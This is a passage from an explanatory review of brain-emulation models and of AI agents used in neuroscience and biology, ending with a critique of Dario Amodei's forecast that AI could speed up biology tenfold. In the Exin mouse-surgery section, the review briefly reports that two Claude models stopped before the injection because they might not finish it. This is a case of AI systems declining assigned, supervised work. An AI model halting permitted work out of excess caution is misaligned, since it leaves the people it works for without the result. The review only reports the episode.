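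Most models beat two simple methods. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other looks up the neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same scene. But the lookup was hard to beat at the end of the 30 seconds. When models received only a few seconds of activity, 53 of 120 runs beat the lookup. With several minutes of activity, the models did better, and the more complex ones scored about the same as each other.

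Emulating a brain depends on how its neurons affect one another. Among the models that worked from a separate activity record for each neuron, those that could combine records from different neurons did not clearly beat those that forecast each neuron from its own past. The size of the dataset may explain this. If every neuron could influence every other, a model would need about 5.1 billion numbers to describe the influences, but the recording contains only about 565 million measurements. When models received only a few seconds of activity, one that worked from the microscope video instead did best, and its lead was largest on the very next measurement. It is unclear whether that lead came from combining signals from different neurons or from using detail that the separate records leave out. Nobody knows how much better a model could do, because some brain activity is random and unpredictable.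 Once proofreaders finish the wiring map of the same fish, modellers can rule out most of the 5.1 billion influences.

### Models trained on many animals

Several groups have since built neural foundation models, which learn from many animals and then adapt to new ones. In *BrainWideBench*, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) compared a range of these models on more than 600 hours of electrode recordings from 139 mice and 276 brain regions. The mice turned a wheel to move a picture to the centre of a screen. The models learned from 126 mice and were tested on the other 13 in three tasks: inferring the mouse's behaviour from its neural activity, predicting the activity of neurons hidden from the model or activity over the next fifth of a second, and identifying each neuron's brain region.

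Training on many mice improved predictions. The best model trained this way explained 19.1 per cent of the variation in the activity of hidden neurons (by a measure suited to spikes), compared with 17.6 per cent for the best model trained on a single session. For predictions of activity over the next fifth of a second, the scores were 17.7 and 15.8 per cent. All four are low, though random firing makes 100 per cent impossible.

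No model did well on every task. The model that best predicted the activity of hidden neurons was less accurate at forecasting future activity than two models trained on single sessions. The model that best decoded behaviour was little better than guessing at identifying brain regions, scoring at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a model built to recognise individual neurons scored 0.65. A model that had learned how the brain works should do well on all of these tasks, so each model probably learned what its own training task rewarded instead.

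### More data or bigger models

Researchers found that language models' errors fell in a regular way as model size, data and computing power grew, a pattern known as a scaling law. They also found that model size and data should grow together. Willeke and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models trained on their 323 recording sessions from mouse visual cortex. They trained models with 1 million to 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 8 to 323 of the sessions and tested them all on the same seven mice.

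The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded values. These scores can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues, who corrected for random variation. "M" stands for million parameters.

| Task | Best earlier model, 8 sessions | OmniMouse 5M, 8 sessions | OmniMouse 5M, 323 sessions | OmniMouse 80M, 323 sessions | OmniMouse 300M, 323 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast a second of activity | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
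| The same, with the video | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Predict neurons from 256 others | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| The same, with the video | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Read the mouse's behaviour | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Gains from larger models stopped at about 80 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. Adding recording sessions kept improving accuracy, especially for the larger models. Willeke and colleagues conclude that data limits the accuracy of brain models, whereas text is so plentiful that model size has been the main driver of progress in language models. A neuroscience laboratory that bought chips to train a bigger model, as an AI company can, would gain almost nothing until somebody recorded more mice.

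The gains from data were modest too. Forty times as many sessions raised the 5M model's forecasting score by 0.04 and its best neural score by 0.08. If each doubling kept adding as much, raising the neural score by another 0.08 would take about 13,000 sessions. In *iBrain*, increasing the training data from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the share of variation explained from 88.2 to 91.4 per cent on one test and from 88.7 to 90.3 per cent on another. Several earlier studies that Willeke and colleagues cite suggest that the variety of the data limits the gains, rather than the number of hours. If so, recording more mice watching similar clips would add little, while recording new tasks and brain regions could add a lot.

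The first two columns of figures suggest that better model design is another way to improve forecasting. With the same eight sessions, a better design raised the forecasting score from 0.12 to 0.18, a larger gain than came afterwards from using forty times as much data. Part of this gain may come from which models were compared, since Willeke and colleagues trained the earlier models themselves and not all of those models were designed for this kind of recording. But Wang and colleagues' model also scored 25 to 46 per cent higher than the previous best model on that model's own data.

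Designing brain models is machine learning research, with a fixed dataset and a script that scores each attempt. AI agents can probably speed it up about as much as they speed up other small machine learning projects, which is true of few other parts of neuroscience. The speedup will last only as long as the existing recordings contain something that current models have missed, and the flat results above 80 million parameters hint that there may not be much left to find.

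Willeke and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that larger and richer recordings might lead to new abilities in brain models, since small improvements in prediction sometimes came with new abilities in language models. So far this is only an analogy. None of their results shows such a change, and language models were trained on vastly more data when these abilities appeared.

### Models built from wiring maps

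Two fruit fly models from 2024 used a different approach. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole-brain model that Schons criticised for its silent neurons. The model has 127,400 neurons, connected as in the wiring map. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and any neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold also fires. Whether a neuron raises or lowers the voltage depends on which transmitter a program predicts it uses. The team took all the other values from earlier studies of flies, except the strength per synapse, which it had to choose.

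The model was good at predicting how a fly begins to eat. When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the real wiring. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the proboscis extend. The model got the response to sugar right for all ten and the effect on the proboscis right for eight. It did worse on the five types that a fly needs to respond to sugar, clearly identifying only three.

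The team then tested the model's predictions in living flies by using light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watching whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of them caused it. Overall, 95 per cent of the predictions were correct, but always predicting no movement would have been correct for 87 per cent of the types. It is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that move the proboscis.

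Shiu and colleagues also applied the model to the circuit a fly uses to clean its antennae. Activating the virtual touch neurons activated a small set of neurons known to belong to that circuit. Feeding and grooming both rely on short chains of neurons from a sense to a movement, for which a wiring map should be most informative.

The model's mistakes show some of what the map leaves out. Virtual neurons don't fire without input, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect if nothing else is active. This probably explains why the model missed one inhibitory cell type that makes real flies extend the proboscis. Another missed type seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the model lacks, since it stopped working when the team blocked a gene needed to make them. Even strong sugar input activated only 455 of the model's neurons, and the team does not expect its firing rates to be accurate.

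Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined wiring data with training on a task. They modelled 45,669 neurons behind a fly's eye that process motion, with about 1.5 million connections. Because neurons of the same type shared the same properties, only 734 parameters remained unknown. The team set these by training the network to detect movement in film clips, using no recordings of neurons. They trained 50 copies and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real flies. Taken together, the copies correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and identified the known neurons that respond to movement in one direction.

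The networks needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted responses to light and dark correctly, but predicted responses to direction poorly. Networks trained on the task but built only from the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. The method also requires knowing what the circuit does. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades before anyone built this network, but for most parts of a human brain nobody could write down the task to train on.

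### From prediction to emulation

The argument for emulating brains with models trained on recordings is that a network that predicts brain activity well enough, in enough situations, must have learned something close to the brain's internal processes. Supporters can point to the shared core's success with pictures outside its training data and to the anatomical information in its readout weights.

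Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, tested this idea on digital twins of mouse visual cortex. They trained eight designs on the same recordings from three freely running mice. The better a twin predicted neurons' activity, the more easily a simple program could read the angle of a line or the presence of a faint pattern from the twin's internal activity. Better predictors also had internal activity that spread over more dimensions, which is closer to real cortex. These results support the optimists. But for two designs with almost the same prediction score, 0.527 and 0.533, the program read the angle of a line with 78 and 61 per cent accuracy. Several internal mechanisms can therefore fit the same recordings equally well, and Lima and colleagues say that digital twins do not model the circuits of cortex.

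Conditions outside the training data cause further problems. All the new stimuli that Wang and colleagues tried were pictures on a screen in front of a head-fixed mouse, and they acknowledge that their twin covers only passive viewing. Lueckmann and colleagues kept one of the fish's nine scenes out of training, and a model that relied on information about the scene did badly on it. Even a later part of the same session can be too different. When Andre and colleagues trained models on the start of a session and tested them on the end, predictions of neural activity were so poor that the test was of little use for comparing the models. They suspect that individual neurons could not be tracked reliably through the session, so they mixed early and late five-minute blocks instead. Supporters reply that wider data would fix this, and Wang and colleagues propose recording freely moving animals,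 more regions and more cell types. That may well work, but the speed of recording would again limit progress.

A harder test is whether a model predicts what happens when someone interferes with the brain. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because a third neuron that nobody recorded drives both. A model trained on passive recordings predicts equally well in either case, but switching on the first neuron changes the second only if the first drives it. A wiring map narrows the possibilities but doesn't determine which one is true. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, some analyses of the fly's map find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread widely, while its own analysis finds small groups of neurons that hardly affect the rest. Researchers would have to stimulate neurons to find out which picture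 is right.

Supporters of models trained on brain recordings can cite *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), in which a model helped choose where to stimulate a monkey's visual cortex, and which pictures to show, to change what the monkey reported seeing. The model's predictions correlated with the changes in behaviour. However, the researchers had used earlier experiments to build the effect of stimulation into the model, including how it weakens with distance from the electrode, so the network had not learned it from passive recordings. On present evidence, the fly model of Shiu and colleagues has passed the clearest test of predicting what happens when researchers interfere with a brain, and it used a wiring map and almost no training.

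None of these models learns from experience as an animal does. After training, a twin's weights stay the same however many videos it is shown, and the connection strengths in the fly models are fixed too. The zebrafish recording includes some learning. In one of its nine conditions, the fish adjusted how hard it swam when the scene responded differently to its tail. But a model could forecast activity during ten minutes of adjustment without learning the rule behind it. To find such rules, researchers would need to record the same neurons before and after animals learn many different things.

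Unrecorded regions are the biggest obstacle for digital twins. Fitting a readout for a neuron requires a recording of that neuron, so a twin of a whole mouse brain would need recordings of all 70 million neurons, unless researchers can infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, as Zanichelli and colleagues propose. The link between readout weights and anatomy in the MICrONS mouse gives some reason to think this is possible. So far, researchers have used this link to predict structure from behaviour, with 32 per cent accuracy for cell types. Emulation would require predicting behaviour from structure, much more accurately and for cells far from the visual cortex.

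The zebrafish could provide the first good test in a vertebrate. When its wiring map is ready, researchers can train one forecasting model with the map and one without, on the same recording, and see how much the map improves the forecasts. They could also hide the activity of some neurons throughout training and test whether the model can predict it from the wiring alone. Success would mean that a map plus a modest number of recordings can replace recording every cell, and would shift much of the remaining work from live animals to microscopes and computers.

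## Reports of AI agents working on biological data

Neuroscientists also use AI agents to interpret the results of finished experiments. Several of these projects have reported very large time savings, but nearly all the figures come from the people who built the agents, and the agents usually started work after the slow part of the research was over.

### A gene atlas of the mouse brain

The largest case in neuroscience is an analysis that OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the Scripps Research institute published in October 2026. It used an atlas of how brain cells change when they lose a particular gene. Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026) describe the atlas in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*. They chose 1,947 genes linked to disease and loaded a virus with molecules that guide the gene-editing tool CRISPR to each one.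 They injected the virus into 74 mice aged 16 days, at a dose low enough that few cells would lose more than one gene. Three to four weeks later they removed the brains, extracted the cell nuclei and measured gene activity in 7.7 million of them.

The mice therefore account for at least 37 days, counted from birth. According to *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, PerturbAI says it made the whole atlas within months. The report gives no more exact figure. PerturbAI (2026) released the atlas in March and credits NVIDIA, the Allen Institute and the instrument maker 10x Genomics with helping to generate and analyse it.

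The interpretation was much faster. OpenAI ran 1,946 agents on GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. Each agent took one disrupted gene, looked at how different cell types had responded, and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The system then combined their reports into a searchable collection that links genes, cell responses and published studies. The whole process took 32 minutes. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* raises the prospect of finding clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in minutes instead of months.

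EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) explains that the researchers projected that a person would need several months to a year, based on assumed times for each gene and each paper rather than on timing anyone. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, or an hour per gene, and three months would allow 15 minutes per gene. Those are reasonable times for reading about one gene, but few scientists would read about all 1,947 in order. They would start with the genes that had the largest effects and begin planning experiments within weeks. Shi and colleagues had already found a good lead by the time they published the atlas: two closely related receptor genes, *Grin2a* and *Grin2b*, had opposite effects on many of the same genes when disrupted in the same type of neuron.

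Much of the apparent gain also comes from running 1,946 agents at once. If each had worked for the full 32 minutes, one agent would have needed about 43 days to do the same work. A laboratory can get this kind of speed-up whenever a job splits into independent pieces, as this one does, with one gene per agent.

The 32 minutes also doesn't include the preparation. The partners had worked together for about a year, and the analysis appeared seven months after the atlas. The group has released its code, so a similar atlas could go through the same system without repeating that work.

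Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the overall speed-up. Suppose that making the atlas takes six months and testing the first lead takes another six. If a person would need three months to a year to interpret the data in between, instant interpretation shortens the project from 15–24 months to 12, a speed-up of 1.25 to 2 times. The speed-up is smaller if the scientists start testing before they finish interpreting the data.

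### How good the leads are

The researchers asked biologists to compare reports from the 1,946 agents with reports from a single agent, without telling them which was which. In 60 judgements on 20 pairs of reports, the biologists preferred the many agents' report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, and called five ties. The judgements are not independent, because several people judged each pair. If there were effectively only 20, the 95 per cent interval around the 75 per cent preference would run from about 51 to 91 per cent, so the preference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

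The comparison was between two sets of AI reports, with none by humans. It also measured opinions, such as how novel a report seemed and how well its evidence supported it. A biologist can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but only an experiment can show whether it is true. In the largest test, the group of agents cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. A long list of references may make a report look better supported than it is.

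One lead concerns *Dctn1*, a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Neurons that lost the gene increased the activity of genes that make cholesterol. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* explains that the agents connected this with earlier research in which faulty cholesterol transport inside cells triggered extra production. The idea is specific enough to test, but that would require measuring cholesterol inside neurons, which the atlas did not do.

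The other lead concerns *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, two genes that work together to control cell growth. Shi and colleagues had found that losing either one had very similar effects across cell types. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) describes an exception that the agents found. In some neurons of the cerebellum, losing *Tsc2* changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between neurons, while losing *Tsc1* had much less effect on those genes.

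This exception could be due to chance. The atlas has a median of 1,795 nuclei per disrupted gene, or an average of about 58 for each of the 31 groups of cell types. Shi and colleagues also report weaker labelling in the cerebellum than in most other regions. Agents that search nearly 2,000 genes across 31 groups will find many differences that a second atlas would not reproduce. A neuroscientist would want to repeat the comparison with more cells before building on it, which would require more mice and another wait of three to four weeks.

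### Searches of databases

Anthropic's best-known biological result also came from a search of existing data. Banyan Hill's *AI Just Discovered Something We Didn’t Know Existed*, an account in an investment newsletter, reports that nearly 1,000 Claude agents worked on the search for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and examined the DNA around the genes that encode them. One agent found an enzyme's gene next to a long series of repeated sequences, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR in bacteria. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. They don't yet know what the system does.

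Researchers in Copenhagen dispute how much of this was Claude's discovery. They say they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, September 2026). If any of that information reached the agents, they had help with the search. If none did, the agents independently found something that people had already found, which would still be impressive but would not have brought the discovery forward by four years.

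Neither version allows a comparison of 21 hours with four years, because the Copenhagen group was presumably trying to work out what the system does, which the agents did not attempt. Measuring the speedup would require knowing how long a person with the same databases would take to notice the same arrangement. The agents' search also produced roughly 3,500 candidate systems, most of which presumably have not yet been tested in experiments.

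A Stanford project better tests whether agents' ideas are right. According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, a "virtual biotech" of 37,000 agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week, work that the researchers said could take human teams years. The agents found that drugs were 48 per cent more likely to reach the market if they acted on genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and behave like an on-off switch. Patterns found by searching past trials usually look stronger than they are, unless the researchers check them on trials they had left out.

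The team also had the agents propose a cancer drug using only information from before January 2025. The agents suggested attaching a toxin to an antibody against the protein B7-H3. In August 2025 a company's drug of this kind received a special designation from the US drug regulator, which the team counts as independent validation. But companies had been testing similar drugs against B7-H3 in patients for several years, so the agents may have repeated an idea already in the literature. The designation is still stronger evidence than a preference score, because it did not depend on anyone's opinion of the agents.

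### Agents that control equipment

Other agents have directed experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to make cell-free protein production cheaper. In this method, scientists make a protein in a mixture that contains the machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes for the mixture, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of producing a test protein by about 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method. People still handled the reagents and improved the laboratory's procedures.

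Batch design, pipetting and the analysis between rounds became faster. It is hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5, because 36,000 reactions would give any sensible search method a good chance of finding a cheaper recipe. The result also covers only one protein.

This experiment resembles machine learning research more than most biology does. Each reaction takes hours, thousands fit on the robots' plates, and a machine can score them by measuring protein. Even so, the agent had to wait for each round. Six rounds of the brain atlas procedure would require 4 to 5.5 months of waiting between injection and harvest, even if mice of the right age were always available.

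*Una inteligencia artificial eligió la terapia y operó el cerebro*, published by Últimas Noticias, reports that an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 operated on the brain of a mouse with epilepsy. Exin Therapeutics, a San Francisco company that works on epilepsy, gave the agent a list of 19 gene therapies and control of motorised surgical equipment with cameras. The agent chose a therapy meant to strengthen a signal that calms brain activity, worked out the injection site from three scientific papers and injected 250 nanolitres. The company had first tried two Claude models more capable than Sonnet 5, but both stopped before the injection because they might not be able to finish it.

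A veterinary surgeon opened the mouse's skull, approved every irreversible step and held a power cut-off switch. When the equipment lost track of its position, the AI agent calculated that the needle would have to travel 34 millimetres along an axis that allowed only 30, and refused to continue. ynet's *ה-AI חשש לפגוע בעכבר; המדענים נאלצו למצוא מודל אחר*, which relays a report in Wired, says the researchers used another agent to correct the code without telling it that surgery was under way. The operation took a little over an hour, compared with about 45 minutes normally.

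The agent therefore made the surgery slower and didn't save anyone time, since the surgeon had to be there throughout. That might change if one surgeon could supervise several machines. The agent may have planned faster than a person would, but Exin has not reported a comparison. The company described the work on social media. It has no data yet on whether the mouse has fewer seizures because it is waiting for the treatment to take effect, and an agent can't shorten that wait.

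### Human times that nobody measured

Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* reports that a user gave Biomni, Stanford's research agent for biomedical scientists, more than 450 files of data on blood glucose, food and physical activity. In 40 minutes, Biomni cleaned the data, drew charts and found patterns that related eating to body temperature. Jure Leskovec, senior author of the Biomni paper, estimates that a person would have needed at least 60 hours, which would make the agent at least 90 times faster. The table compares this with the other cases that include a human time.

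| Task | Time with agents | Time for people | Basis of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the mouse-brain atlas | 32 minutes | months to a year | assumed time per gene and paper |
| Analyse 450 files of health data | 40 minutes | 60 hours or more | senior author's estimate |
| Catalogue 50,000 clinical trials | under a week | years | researchers' estimate |
| Inject a mouse's brain | just over an hour | about 45 minutes | usual length of the operation |

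The agent was slower only in the operation, which was also the only task whose normal duration was known. That is a reason to be careful with the other three rows, where the agent's developers had to estimate how long people would have taken to do work that nobody did. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI even on tasks they had just finished. However, one operation with a technical fault is poor evidence about surgery in general, and controlling a needle is very different from reading papers.

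The agents were almost certainly faster at the tasks they performed, since a 90-fold gain would still be ninefold if Leskovec's estimate were ten times too high. The choice of cases matters more than errors in the estimates, because a company that tries agents on many datasets will publish the ones where they found something interesting. Readers don't see the datasets where the agents found nothing, or the time scientists spent checking false leads. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, by contrast, counted every participant who failed.

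### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In the preprint review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) identifies checking results as the main difficulty. In mathematics and in searches for better computer programs, a computer can check each candidate quickly and cheaply, so agents can generate enormous numbers and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik considers the evidence for a full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still largely anecdotal.

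Faster analysis could therefore leave more hypotheses waiting to be tested with the same lab space and animals. If a laboratory can test N hypotheses a year and a share p of them turn out to be right, it makes N × p findings a year. When it already has more hypotheses than it can test, adding more doesn't change N. The extra hypotheses help only if the laboratory can use them to choose better ones to test, which raises p.

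As a hypothetical example, a laboratory that tests 20 leads a year and finds that one in ten is right makes two findings a year. If agents gave it one lead for each of the atlas's 1,947 genes, testing them all would take about 97 years. If the agents also ranked the leads so well that three in ten of those tested were right, the laboratory would make six findings a year. Perfect ranking would raise that to 20, ten times the original number, and only faster tests could raise it further. In general, if a fraction p of the leads a laboratory tests are already right, better ranking can multiply its findings by at most 1/p, so a laboratory whose guesses are right half the time could at most double its output.

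Sarah Teichmann, a stem cell scientist at Cambridge, hopes that AI will help researchers turn unexpected observations into new questions, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). A companion EconoTimes report says she also expects it to help them choose findings to follow up. The value of agents to a busy laboratory depends on that second ability, but the reports include the fewest measurements of it. PerturbAI's partners have tested none of their leads so far. The Stanford team now plans to test more of its agents' targets in the laboratory and count how many are confirmed, which would provide an estimate of p.

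Machine learning has a backlog too, but researchers can clear it much faster. At the rate Karpathy gives for *autoresearch*, one GPU could try 1,947 changes to a small model in about a week. The agent that improved a commercial recommendation system would need about six weeks to try the same number, testing seven in parallel. Machine learning researchers can therefore use agents with mediocre judgement, while neuroscientists need agents whose first few suggestions are good. Agents also learn more slowly in neuroscience, because a model that gets 20 results a year, some of them ambiguous, has little evidence about which of its ideas were good.

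Laboratories can clear part of the backlog without new animals. Shi and colleagues compared their atlas with published studies of mice that lacked one of five genes, and the changes in gene activity correlated at 0.48 to 0.85. Agents could run this check on any lead about a gene that researchers have already removed from mice. The check is inexpensive but imperfect, since even two real experiments on the same gene agreed only moderately in one case.

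Cultured cells are another option. Luo Lab's *tale two subunits and 1945 more suspects*, a commentary on the atlas from a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, notes that they offer speed and throughput but that questions about disease need the intact brain. In the atlas data, the effects of losing *Mef2c* in neurons correlated at 0.7 with those in mice, but at only 0.05 with those in cultured microglia, the brain's immune cells. A laboratory that tested a lead about neurons in the wrong cells could easily reject a correct idea.

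The atlas shows how to raise N. Shi and colleagues tested about 26 genes per mouse, instead of breeding a separate line of mice for each gene as a traditional study would. Gene editing, viruses and cheap sequencing made this possible, without help from the agents. Testing many genes in one mouse works because researchers can identify the gene each cell is missing and measure the cell's response from the same nucleus. It would not work as well for questions about seizures or behaviour, which depend on the whole animal.

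For brain emulation, a typical lead would be a rule linking a neuron's structure to its behaviour, the kind Zanichelli and colleagues hope to find. Agents could propose thousands of such rules from the MICrONS data in an afternoon, and a computer could test each one on neurons the agents had not seen. But checking whether a rule also holds in another region, another animal or a brain that is learning would require new recordings, so the leads would again have to wait for experiments.

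## The argument that AI could do decades of biology in years

Untested leads would pile up less if AI could also run the experiments and invent faster ways of doing them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who once built probes for studying small groups of neurons, argues that it eventually will. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, an overall speed-up of roughly tenfold.

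He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work alone for weeks, direct laboratory robots or human technicians, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The five to ten years start only when such a system exists. The essay gives no estimate for pre-transformative tools, which are weaker by definition. They should speed up biology less, so tenfold is a rough ceiling on their effect if the argument is right.

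### How intelligence speeds up biology

Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit the value of intelligence: the speed of cells, animals and machines; missing data; systems too complex to predict; human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials; and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around some of them. It might, for example, develop cell culture tests that replace tests in live animals.

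He then argues that a few discoveries drive most of biology. About one major discovery comes each year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing or optogenetics, and together these arguably account for more than half of all progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Successful projects were also often small ones that nobody had thought promising. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on many at once.

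He limits his estimate to a tenfold speedup because some discoveries depend on others, and because experiments and new instruments take time and rarely work at the first attempt. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because he thinks there is a fixed minimum delay but much of the work can be done in parallel.

The tenfold gain applies first to the major discoveries. If they drive half of all progress and the other half continued at its old pace, biology would speed up 5.5 times, and 50 to 100 years of progress would take 9 to 18 years. Amodei gets a tenfold speedup overall by assuming that the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument, because much of the slow laboratory work happens when scientists put a new tool to use. Neuroscientists have had optogenetics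 for about two decades and still have to prepare each animal for it.

The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight, because in the 1980s nobody could tell which of the many unexplained features of bacteria would prove useful. Anthropic's agents have since repeated the easier half of the work by spotting an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, but the company still has to find out what it does.

### Neuroscience and uploading

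Amodei expects neuroscience to speed up as much as the rest of biology, for the same reasons. He names four routes: drugs and genetics, tools that measure and control individual neurons, computational neuroscience, and better behavioural treatments. His main goal is to cure mental illness, which he thinks ordinary research would mostly achieve within a century.

The second and third routes matter most for emulation. He points out that experiments on artificial networks are much easier than experiments on brains, and that researchers have found in mice a mechanism that others first discovered in an AI system. He also suspects that the details of how individual neurons communicate are irrelevant to most interesting questions about how brains compute. That may be true for understanding the brain, but an emulation has to reproduce many of those details, so a rapid gain in understanding might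 bring emulation only slightly closer.

Amodei's forecast, one of the most optimistic for neuroscience, excludes emulation, the one achievement that the emulation-first strategy needs. He considers uploading a mind almost certainly possible in principle, but thinks technical and social obstacles probably put it outside the five to ten years his forecast covers, even with powerful AI. If AI fits 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress into that period, uploading would be more than half a century away at today's pace, whereas Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s. The comparison is loose, since AI might not help overcome the social obstacles any faster.

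### What Amodei has said since 2024

Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* says that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

Dario Amodei has been more cautious about biology. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July 2026 he told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them, and research infrastructure. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that in August he repeated the tenfold claim on X and said he expected early signs of progress within months.

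Amodei made his boldest prediction on 10 November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. In Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, he says that these diseases, along with heart disease and mental illness, will be gone in less than a decade. The essay's timeline began with the arrival of powerful AI, while this one seems to have begun already. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (2026) notes that three months earlier he had called the promise that AI will cure cancer a cliché that most people find deceptive.

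### Missing data

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the publisher Asimov Press, shares Amodei's hopes but thinks the essay covers laboratory work too briefly. In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), he argues that biologists still need experiments to answer even simple questions. For example, they can't know whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. Building a virtual cell, a computer model that could answer such questions, would require far better measurements of real cells.

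Animal experiments don't always give clear data. When researchers deleted a gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40 per cent died soon after birth, and the others seemed entirely normal. McCarty explains that other proteins can often do the work of a missing one. Results in mice also don't always hold in people, and when they don't, an AI that ran ten times as many mouse experiments would only get misleading results faster. Amodei hopes that AI will develop animal and cell models that predict human responses better. But researchers can confirm that a model is better only by comparing its predictions with results in humans, which are the slowest to collect.

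Amodei responds to the complaint about data that critics picture AI as a program for analysing data, while he means a virtual biologist that also decides what to measure and invents ways to measure it. This is a fair answer to the objection that AI can't produce new data, but it leaves open how long the data will take to collect. Today's tools are also closer to what the critics picture. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes agents that take over time-consuming analysis and coordination, and presents them more as a way to remove delays than as a source of breakthroughs.

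Drug company executives mostly object that trials in people are slow. Kalinic quotes Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, saying that much of biology is still unknown and that proof in humans takes the longest. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called Amodei's timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tested about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. That is a fair account of existing tools, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system could do.

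Others doubt that a lack of intelligence is what holds medicine back. Amodei suggested to Patel that better drugs might cut clinical trials to about a year. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo replies that a shortage of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. The economist Tyler Cowen, responding to Amodei's 2024 essay in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), gives more weight than Amodei does to human failings, institutions and the law.

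These objections apply only partly to emulation. Mapping a mouse brain doesn't require a drug regulator's approval, so the long trials don't delay it. But researchers who want to put electrodes or new genes into living human brains would face similar rules, and the lack of data affects emulation at least as badly as it affects medicine.

### Rising effort for the same progress

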